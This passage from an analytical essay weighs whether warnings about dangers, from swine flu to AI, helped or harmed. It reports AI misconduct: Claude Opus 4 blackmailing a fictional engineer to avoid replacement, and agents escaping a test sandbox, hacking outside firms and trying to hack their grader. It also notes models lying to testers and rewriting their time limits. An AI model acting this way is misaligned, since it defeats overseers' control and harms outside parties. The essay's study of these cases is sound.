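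There was a better plan, however. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, came to favor making the vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared elsewhere. By October, eight months had passed, including a winter in the southern hemisphere, with no sign of the virus outside the base, which was good evidence against a pandemic. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that influenza could cross the country faster than doctors could give the injections. That was a serious objection, but it was a stronger reason to prepare the clinics than to start vaccinating. Ford's officials had decided on both production and vaccination in March, and the plan did not require them to reconsider vaccination before the injections began.

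### Overpopulation and coercion

The remedies for overpopulation did far more harm. During the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, her son Sanjay led a drive to sterilize the poor. Officials had quotas to meet, and some withheld pay or permits from people who refused the operation. In some places the police rounded men up. Sterilizations rose from about 1.4 million in the financial year 1974–75 to 8.3 million in 1976–77. An official inquiry later counted more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations.

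China's one-child policy, introduced in 1979 and 1980, lasted until the end of 2015. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors carried out about 21 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions, many of them on women who had no real choice.

Landau-Taylor attributes both policies to readers who took *The Limits to Growth* too literally. The 1972 book used computer models to show how growth in population and industry might end in collapse. But he gives no evidence for this link, and India had already begun a national family-planning programme in 1952, 20 years before that book and 16 years before Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*.

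Western alarm about population still put pressure on India. In the 1960s President Lyndon Johnson held back food aid partly to make the country do more about birth control. Ehrlich wrote in his book that the United States should have pressed India to carry out a proposal to sterilize every man with three or more children. In November 1976, at the height of the drive, McNamara, by then president of the World Bank, praised India for dealing with its population problem. The historian Matthew Connelly argues in *Fatal Misconception* (2008) that an international movement for population control had prepared the way for such abuses.

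Without that movement, India would probably still have promoted birth control, but with less foreign money and encouragement. Even the loudest warnings probably would not have led to 8 million operations a year while India had a free press and courts that could protect people. Anger about sterilization was among the main reasons voters removed Gandhi in March 1977. The number of operations fell below a million in the following year, so the coercion set back the policy it was supposed to serve.

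In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes how Song Jian, a Chinese missile-guidance scientist, came across European work in the tradition of *The Limits to Growth* on a trip abroad in 1978. He and his colleagues then calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. Greenhalgh argues that the apparent precision of this figure helped persuade China's leaders that only a one-child limit would be enough.

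Others think Song gave scientific cover to a decision politicians were already making. Senior officials were calling for one child per couple during 1979, and newspapers did not publish his projections until early 1980. China had also pushed couples to have fewer children throughout the 1970s, and the average had fallen from nearly six per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979. China would very likely have adopted some kind of strict policy without the Western models. The models may have made it stricter, which could have affected millions of families, but nobody can say how many.

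The health experiments show that a frightening message is usually more effective when it includes a remedy, but the remedy Ehrlich named was monstrous.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A private citizen who hears a warning may also act on it. Federal authorities say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, setting a gate on fire. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that he then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, smashed its glass doors with a chair and told guards that he would burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. He faces federal charges and state charges that include attempted murder.

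Police found a document on Moreno-Gama, the suspect charged in the firebombing, that listed AI leaders and contained the phrase "our impending extinction", according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. Its writer said that if he was going to advocate killing, he must lead by example. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama had told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Two years earlier, he had been active on a forum of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack.

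Abrams links apocalyptic talk to such violence, arguing that people who think the end is near will take greater risks and feel less bound by ordinary moral rules. The Islamic State has used this belief to recruit followers and excuse its brutality. Abrams's examples of apocalyptic talk include Altman's own Senate testimony about his worst fears. In Bostrom's terms, this risk is an evocation hazard, in which a vivid presentation sets off mental states that a dry account would not.

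The document is good evidence of what the suspect believed, if he wrote it, but it can't show that he would have been peaceful without that belief. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June the police were also looking for a young woman who might have helped him. No trial has yet tested any of this.

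Abrams's other examples are weaker. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", sent bombs for nearly twenty years because he hated industrial society, without any warnings from AI executives. Abrams also mentions the Zizians, a small group whose leader came to see AI as a threat and approved of violence to stop it. Police have linked the group to six deaths, but the dead include a landlord, a Border Patrol agent and members of the group itself, so AI is an unlikely motive for most of the killings. She also cites a poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Hardly any of them attack anyone, so this belief cannot by itself explain much violence.

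But even a rare danger matters when the audience is large. If one listener in 50 million turns violent because of a warning, an audience of 150 million would produce three attackers on average. Accuracy doesn't remove that risk, because an accurate extinction warning is still terrifying. Abrams wants the discussion to rest on facts instead of fear, which is good advice for people who exaggerate but much less help to someone who has looked at the facts and is afraid.

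### Warnings as training data

Companies pretrain AI models on internet text that includes many predictions that AI will deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. A model that has learned to predict such text might behave as these predictions describe when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several models from scratch on the same kind of web text and changed only what it contained about AI. One model got the ordinary mixture. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories of evil machines such as HAL 9000. Two more got the ordinary mixture plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. Each model then answered thousands of questions that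 described a situation and offered a good and a bad course of action. One set of questions involved situations like those in the artificial documents. A second set covered different situations, to test whether any effect extended beyond the documents.

| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
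| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model did better on both sets, so text about AI seems to influence how a model answers. But the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, including science fiction, so the result can't be attributed to warnings in particular. The extra bad documents are closer to a test of warnings, and they had little effect, adding six points on the matching questions and nothing on the others. A model guessing between the two options would make the bad choice half the time, so 51% is little evidence of malice.

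After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model given extra bad documents made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen a lot of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the documents only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the harm lasted.

The researchers also used a very large amount of bad examples, adding about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the main stage of training, as much text as 700,000 essays of 5,000 words. The models were far smaller than current commercial ones and could only answer short questions, so nobody knows how the effect would change in a large model that carries out long tasks.

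In tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The research behind this statement, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It considers whether Anthropic's later training accidentally rewarded such behavior, and concludes that the training mostly failed to cover such situations, so Claude fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, "most likely" from science fiction. Claude also behaved worse when the AI in the test had a different name, which fits that explanation.

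Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that good stories help, but it doesn't show that bad ones caused the blackmail. The team did not test that by removing the science fiction and training the model again.

The documents a model is given can also affect how far one kind of misbehavior leads to others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which a model that learned to cheat on its tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. The wider misbehavior disappeared when the researchers gave the model documents that broke the association between this cheating and bad behavior in general.

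Developers can therefore reduce this harm without anyone having to stop publishing warnings. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Many of those examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. Adding them lowered the models' average performance on tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. If researchers stopped writing about how AI might deceive people, it would also be harder for everyone else to prepare for such deception.

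### Grading the evidence

The middle column of the table shows the strength of the evidence that the warning contributed to what followed, and the last column shows the strength of the evidence that silence would have meant less harm. "Strong" evidence is an experiment, a clear and undisputed causal chain, or a direct statement by somebody involved. "Moderate" evidence favors one answer, but other causes could explain much of the outcome. "Weak" evidence hardly favors either answer.

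| Case | Did the warning contribute? | Would silence have meant less harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda's interest in chemical and biological weapons | Strong: its deputy leader wrote that it did | Weak: the Tokyo attack had already publicized such weapons |
| Einstein's letter and the American bomb | Moderate: it led to the first committee | Weak: the MAUD report prompted the decision |
| Missile gap and the American build-up | Moderate: it raised political pressure | Weak: the build-up began earlier and outlasted the scare |
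| AI warnings and DeepMind | Moderate: early money came from people worried about AI | Weak: the founders already wanted to build AGI |
| AI warnings and OpenAI | Strong: founders gave the danger as a reason | Moderate for the company, weak for the technology |
| AI warnings and Anthropic | Strong: founders cited safety | Weak: they already built models at OpenAI |
| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | Strong: the campaign was a direct response | Strong: nobody would have received the vaccine |
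| Forced sterilization in India | Moderate: foreign governments and lenders encouraged birth control | Weak: the programme was older, and the Emergency made coercion possible |
| China's one-child policy | Moderate: Song's route is documented but disputed | Weak: strict limits were already on the way |
| Attack on Altman's home | Moderate: the document speaks of extinction, but no court has tested the case | Weak: one case, with other possible causes |
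| Misbehaving AI models | Strong for text about AI in small models, weak for warnings | Weak: extra bad examples had little effect, and good ones helped far more |

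## What warnings about AI have led to

Between March 2023 and September 2026, people who build or study AI published five prominent warnings. Thousands of people signed some of them, and the head of a leading company wrote the last. Each is dated and in writing, so readers can check what the warners wanted. It is harder to tell whether a warning caused what followed. The best evidence is a decision-maker citing the warning when announcing a decision. It also helps if people who gave the warning worked in the offices that carried out the decision.

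### A pause that nobody took

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

No laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his new AI company in July. No model clearly better than GPT-4 came out in the next six months, and OpenAI said in April that it was not yet training GPT-5, but this doesn't show that the letter worked, because large models take many months to train and test anyway. In December Google announced Gemini Ultra, which it said beat GPT-4 on most tests, so Google had evidently not paused its work.

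The letter also contained a longer list of requests that got much less attention. The signatories wanted regulators dedicated to AI, independent audits, oversight of the largest collections of computer chips, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Governments did some of this within a year. In April 2023 Britain promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. In October President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. In December negotiators in Brussels agreed on the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on the makers of the most capable models.

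The letter had little to do with the European law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that same month that EU lawmakers were already negotiating sweeping rules, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The letter may have had more influence in Britain. As it was making news, the British government published a paper in which it promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation". Extreme risks were not yet a priority for the government, but they became one within weeks. The obvious rival explanation for that change is ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November and which had shown ministers and the public what these systems could do.

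### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton.

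The statement named no decision-maker and no remedy, though the experiments on frightening messages suggest that a warning should name both. Yet its influence is easier to trace than that of any other AI warning. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in an October speech announcing an AI Safety Institute to test new models. A week later, at the summit Sunak had called at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The following May, at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would hold a model back.

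The institute grew out of a taskforce that Britain had promised in April, before the statement. Sunak chose the investor Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Two months earlier, Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI". Sunak also badly wanted Britain to be a centre of the industry, and he had met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, six days before the statement came out. Their private conversations with him may have mattered more than the statement they signed. But the statement did let Sunak talk about human extinction without seeming eccentric, since he could point to a Nobel-level scientist and the heads of the companies concerned.

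Goudarzi asked why the signers would release and keep improving a technology that frightened them. The statement required nothing of them, which is probably why so many senior people signed. The heads of the leading laboratories had not signed the March letter, which would have delayed their work by six months. People who issue warnings may need one letter to attract famous signatures and another to ask for a specific, demanding action.

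### Veto, repeal and the states

Much of what governments did in 2023 was easy to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, marks it as defunct. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Both countries kept their AI safety institutes but removed "safety" from the names. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

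In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits if a model caused a disaster. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the one-sentence statement, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

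Newsom also asked a group of experts what California should do instead. A year to the day after the veto, he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which drew on their report. The act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects some whistleblowers. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

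As with asbestos, whether the warning led to action depends on when one judges it. On the day of the veto, California had ignored the warning. A year later, it had enacted a weaker version of the bill, which does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

### From a ban to a request for brakes

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, which now has more than 134,000 signatories. They want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They did not say who should impose the prohibition, and a year later nobody had imposed one. In December 2025 Trump instead ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws in court. The closest thing to a result is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence permanently. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats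 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) mentions it among the proposals before Congress, but it has not passed.

The next warning, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the AI companies in July 2026 and was much more modest. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signers. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they wanted the ability to slow development but were not yet asking anyone to use it.

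This letter had a clear addressee and made a request that would take very little to fulfill. Signing it also carried little risk. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so OpenAI's employees were hardly defying their boss. The signers said, as Anthropic had when it dropped its pledge to pause, that competition kept any company from slowing down alone, so they turned to the government.

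On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

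Amodei's rivals responded almost at once. Altman promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither of them endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Musk's xAI had just raised $20 billion to speed up. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

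The second and third steps depend on governments, and he made no progress with them at first. Trump refused to slow development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that week that Congress had no consensus.

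Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with six companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump evidently objected to slowing down, not to every kind of supervision. Amodei counts the accord as support for steps like his first one. But under the accord each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditor may see much less than an evaluator who works on site every day.

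| Warning | Request and addressee | Done within a year | Other plausible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI companies: stop training beyond GPT-4 for six months. Governments: enforce this, and create regulators and audits | No pause. British taskforce, Biden's order, deal on the EU's AI Act | ChatGPT; EU rules under way since 2021 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody named: make the risk of extinction a global priority | Bletchley summit, British and American institutes, promises from 16 companies | ChatGPT; Sunak's hopes for British industry; private meetings |
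| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody named: prohibit superintelligence for now | No prohibition. New York's law, which is far weaker | New York's legislature had passed its bill before the statement |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | US government: help to build international tools for pacing AI | By December: an incident hotline with China, a draft bill on pacing | Break-ins by AI agents; US–China trade talks; the election |
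| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Companies: admit evaluators. Governments: coordinate the pace | By December: two companies agree to evaluators, voluntary accord, no limit on pace | Break-ins; public worry after Coxon's resignation |

Decision-makers took inexpensive measures such as holding summits, founding institutes, asking for reports and hiring auditors, but they refused every request that would have delayed a company's next model. This is roughly what one would expect under the cost-loss rule from people who think the danger is real but unlikely. Politicians who saw the danger as remote also had an economic reason to refuse, since around 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios.

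No warning in the table clearly made a government less likely to act. Trump refused to slow AI down when he answered Amodei, but it is hard to believe that he would have slowed it down if Amodei had said nothing, since he had revoked Biden's order and attacked the state laws long before Amodei's essay.

### Washington from October to December 2026

The White House set up a Super Intelligence Force after the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Force told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December its members met the signatories to set deadlines. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards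 for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The White House has no legal means of enforcing these deadlines.

The elections of 3 November changed Congress more than any letter had. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers. Data centers use a lot of electricity and water, and many people don't want one next door, so these results don't show that people were voting about extinction.

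The bills are closer to what the warners wanted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican co-sponsor, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models may improve or the resources that go into developing them.

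An idea similar to that last provision appeared in the March 2023 letter, which quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used, and added that the day had come. Such an idea reached the text of a federal bill three and a half years later, although in 2025 most people would have said it had no chance.

None of the three is law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override him. The companies' own plans have not satisfied even friendly critics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further, but finds the safety standard that Anthropic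 holds up to the rest of the industry "woefully inadequate".

### What the break-ins did

Two events in 2026 moved people to act when arguments had not. One was Anthropic's disclosure on 7 April that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for almost two decades. President Trump had dismissed guardrails, but Axios says the disclosure jolted his administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing bill as a formal version of what the administration already does, which amounts to a kind of approval system.

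The second event was the break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI later said that one such pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic found that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

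In 2023 Altman, who had read the case for extinction risk, signed a one-sentence statement about it and continued training AI models. In 2026 his company stopped training within weeks of an attack in which nobody was hurt. These cases allow an unusually direct comparison between the effects of an argument and an event, because they involve the same person and company.

This case is imperfect evidence, though, because the attack was also new information. Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act on their own or deceive anybody very well, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks he would now know what to do with an extra year or two. On this view, the companies were responding to better evidence, rather than being frightened by an accident into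 accepting a good argument they had ignored. But the March letter's other requests, for audits and oversight, made as much sense in 2023 as they do now, and companies and governments could have used those three years to set them up.

The pauses were also much smaller than the one the 2023 signatories had wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped particular kinds of training while they repaired their controls, then resumed. A company whose software breaks into other companies has to find out how it happened, and its lawyers would insist on this even without any warnings about superintelligence.

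Amodei's essay suggests that the earlier warnings did affect the response. He concedes that the damage was minimal and that the incident is easy to dismiss. He takes it seriously because he imagines the same behavior in a more capable swarm of agents, which he fears could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Someone who had never heard of misaligned AI would more likely have seen an embarrassing security lapse. Amodei also relies on METR's investigation of the attack. METR began in 2022 as a project to test whether AI models could become dangerous on their own. The employees' letter came out only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, which is hardly enough time to agree on a text with OpenAI and collect 1,200 signatures, so its organisers had probably started before they knew about the attack.

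Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, responded to both the break-ins and the employees' letter. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), a statement from his office, gives the break-ins as his reason for wanting mandatory rules and supports the letter. He needed the break-ins to see that action was urgent, and he relied on the letter to know what to ask for.

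If warnings work this way, anyone who judges them in a quiet year will underrate them. Suppose the chance of action is 5% when there has been neither a warning nor an incident, 10% after a warning alone, 30% after an incident alone and 60% after both. In a quiet year the warning adds 5 percentage points. If there is a 20% chance of an incident, which the warning doesn't affect, it adds

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points

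on average, and more than half of that comes from the years with an incident. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the difference between r1 and r0 in the formula for the value of a warning isn't a fixed number, because it depends on what else happens while people still remember the warning.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Many people who worry about AI hope that a "warning shot" will prompt action. By this they mean an accident or attack that alarms everybody but is not itself the catastrophe. There is some historical support for this hope. Americans knew by August 1957 that the Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile, and not much changed. The Soviets launched Sputnik in October, and within a year Congress had passed a law that put large sums into science teaching. But the shock also made Americans race harder, and a frightening AI incident could likewise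 persuade a government that it must get ahead of its rivals.

In August 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued against waiting for a warning shot in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that a superintelligence that turned on people would win, so any failed attack would have to come from a much weaker system, and people might then draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist made a bioweapon with the help of AI, companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend it. They also argued that danger doesn't rise in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the early signs may never be very alarming.

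Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that societies learn much from shocks. COVID-19 killed millions of people and might conceivably have started in a laboratory, yet governments did not agree to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from Iraq that a shock helps whoever already has a plan. They also contrast AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause and fix it. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behavior becomes rare.

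In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from his case that the most easily alarmed person always raises the alarm first, when the technology doesn't yet justify it, and that others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved enough to justify the alarm, they have got used to dismissing it, and nobody can easily raise the subject again.

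People stop taking a whole type of event seriously, whoever reports it, whereas in an ordinary cry-wolf effect they stop believing a particular source. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples in which researchers caught models lying to their testers, trying to overwrite their successors and rewriting their own time limits. Each time, somebody could say the setting was artificial or the model was only playing a part, and the world, as the two put it, did nothing.

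Yudkowsky and Soares expected this to continue, writing that it wouldn't be news when AIs tried a little harder to escape. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents did escape, and it was news all over the world. Two companies paused some training, over a thousand employees asked for government help, and a congressman cited the incident as a reason for new laws. People didn't just blame criminals for misusing AI. They also drew something close to the lesson Yudkowsky and Soares wanted, that developers may lose control of their own systems. So earlier dismissals had not made it impossible to raise the subject of escaping AIs again. The strong form of the Lemoine effect did not hold here, though the effect may still hold for the question Lemoine himself raised.

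Events have given more support to other parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Trump called the danger a hoax two months after the attack, and no government has yet limited the pace of development. METR and OpenAI could establish what the agents did, including their attempt to hack the program that graded them, but this isn't the same as finding a fault like the frayed wire in Apollo 1. As Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, the people who made the most of the incident already had a proposal. No smaller incident can refute the two writers' central fear, that the first unmistakable sign will come too late.

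### Whether attention came too early

In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, worried that that spring's campaign to warn about AI had succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away. If so, the politicians and scientists who had staked their reputations on the danger would look silly by about 2028. People would remember the episode as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, just as the risk was becoming serious and their support mattered most. He wanted campaigners to keep warning people, but to admit that nobody knew when such AI would arrive and not to assume they had won.

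Some who read his argument replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would laugh. Others thought a stream of useful, harmless products would make the danger look imaginary.

For about two years events went much as he had feared. In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong because no single model had raced ahead of the rest. By then officials had revoked Biden's order and taken safety off the agenda of international summits. But a Republican president would probably have revoked a Democratic president's order anyway, and the rivalry with China was a reason to hurry with or without the early warnings. Sacks's remark is evidence that opponents found those warnings a convenient target, but not that they would have favored regulation otherwise.

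The damage also didn't last. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and several of the executives who had signed in 2023 were warning again, to a larger audience. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument hasn't been fairly tested, because he was writing about a world in which progress was slow, and progress has been fast. If AI now stalls for ten years, that could still test it, because the warnings of 2026 are louder than those of 2023 and some give dates.

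Early attention to AI also gave governments more time to prepare, which has to be weighed against this risk. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, Britain had been testing advanced models for more than two years, and California's lawmakers had failed once and tried again. New institutions take time to set up. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, so if nobody had worried about AI until July 2026, the first inspectors might not have started work before 2028.

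## When and how people with a public platform should warn

The people who warned about AI in 2023 had to decide whether to speak before most of the public could see any danger. Anyone with a large following who comes to believe in a serious threat faces the same decision. Some people think such a person has a duty to warn, while others advise holding back because of the likely side effects. Others would approach decision-makers privately first, and some think speakers should say what they believe without trying to predict the effect.

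### A duty to warn

NASA and Thiokol had managers whose job was to assess the engineers' warnings about Challenger, so everybody knew who was responsible when the managers got it wrong. A new danger may have no institution to assess warnings about it. Price makes a good argument that until somebody creates one, the responsibility for assessing them falls on whoever can influence the discussion, including scientific journals, national academies and prominent individuals.

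People with a public platform should speak if they know something about a danger that decision-makers don't, or can reach people whom other warners can't. They should never tell an audience that it is safe when they think it isn't. This duty is easier to defend than a duty to warn about every credible danger, which would be too demanding. Solar storms, large volcanic eruptions and drug-resistant bacteria are all credible dangers, and a speaker who warned about everything of this kind would give officials no idea where to start. Repeating a warning that many others have already given also adds very little.

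### Restraint and private warnings

Holding back is right for some details, such as instructions for making a weapon. It works less well as a general policy, because when well-informed people keep quiet, the audience more often hears from somebody less careful than hears nothing.

Warning privately first works well when one person or company can fix the problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the company responsible 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. The company gets time to protect its customers before criminals learn about the flaw, and the deadline stops it from ignoring the report, as it otherwise might. Private warnings are of little use when the remedy needs public support, or when the only person with the power to act is the one causing the danger.

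A private warning can also correct the experts and leave the public misinformed. Adrian Kent, the physicist who wrote *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticised the early safety report on the American particle collider that Johnson discusses. The report's writers accepted his point and removed the claim that the margin of error was comfortable. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never told the public about the change or asked the government to approve the experiment again. In April 2003 its website still sent readers to the first version, which included the withdrawn claim. Physicists did have other, convincing reasons to think the collider was safe.

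### What a large audience changes

A speaker with two million followers can put pressure on a minister through voters and journalists, which an unknown engineer can't do. But people who repeat the speaker's warning often drop its qualifications. If each retelling has a 70% chance of keeping the words "unlikely but possible", only about 34% of the people who hear the warning after three retellings will hear those words (0.7³).

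The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind", in which scientists must tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but also need media coverage and so have to "offer up scary scenarios". He said each scientist had to balance honesty and effectiveness, and he hoped that meant being both honest and effective. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) point out in *Climate change prediction* that critics often quote the part about scary scenarios without the rest, as if he had recommended exaggeration.

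Famous people's mistaken warnings also do more harm to others who warn, as Ehrlich's famine predictions did. A well-known speaker therefore needs better evidence than an obscure one before announcing a date or a high probability. Even a famous speaker needs much less evidence to say that somebody should investigate a danger.

### When one person can decide for everybody

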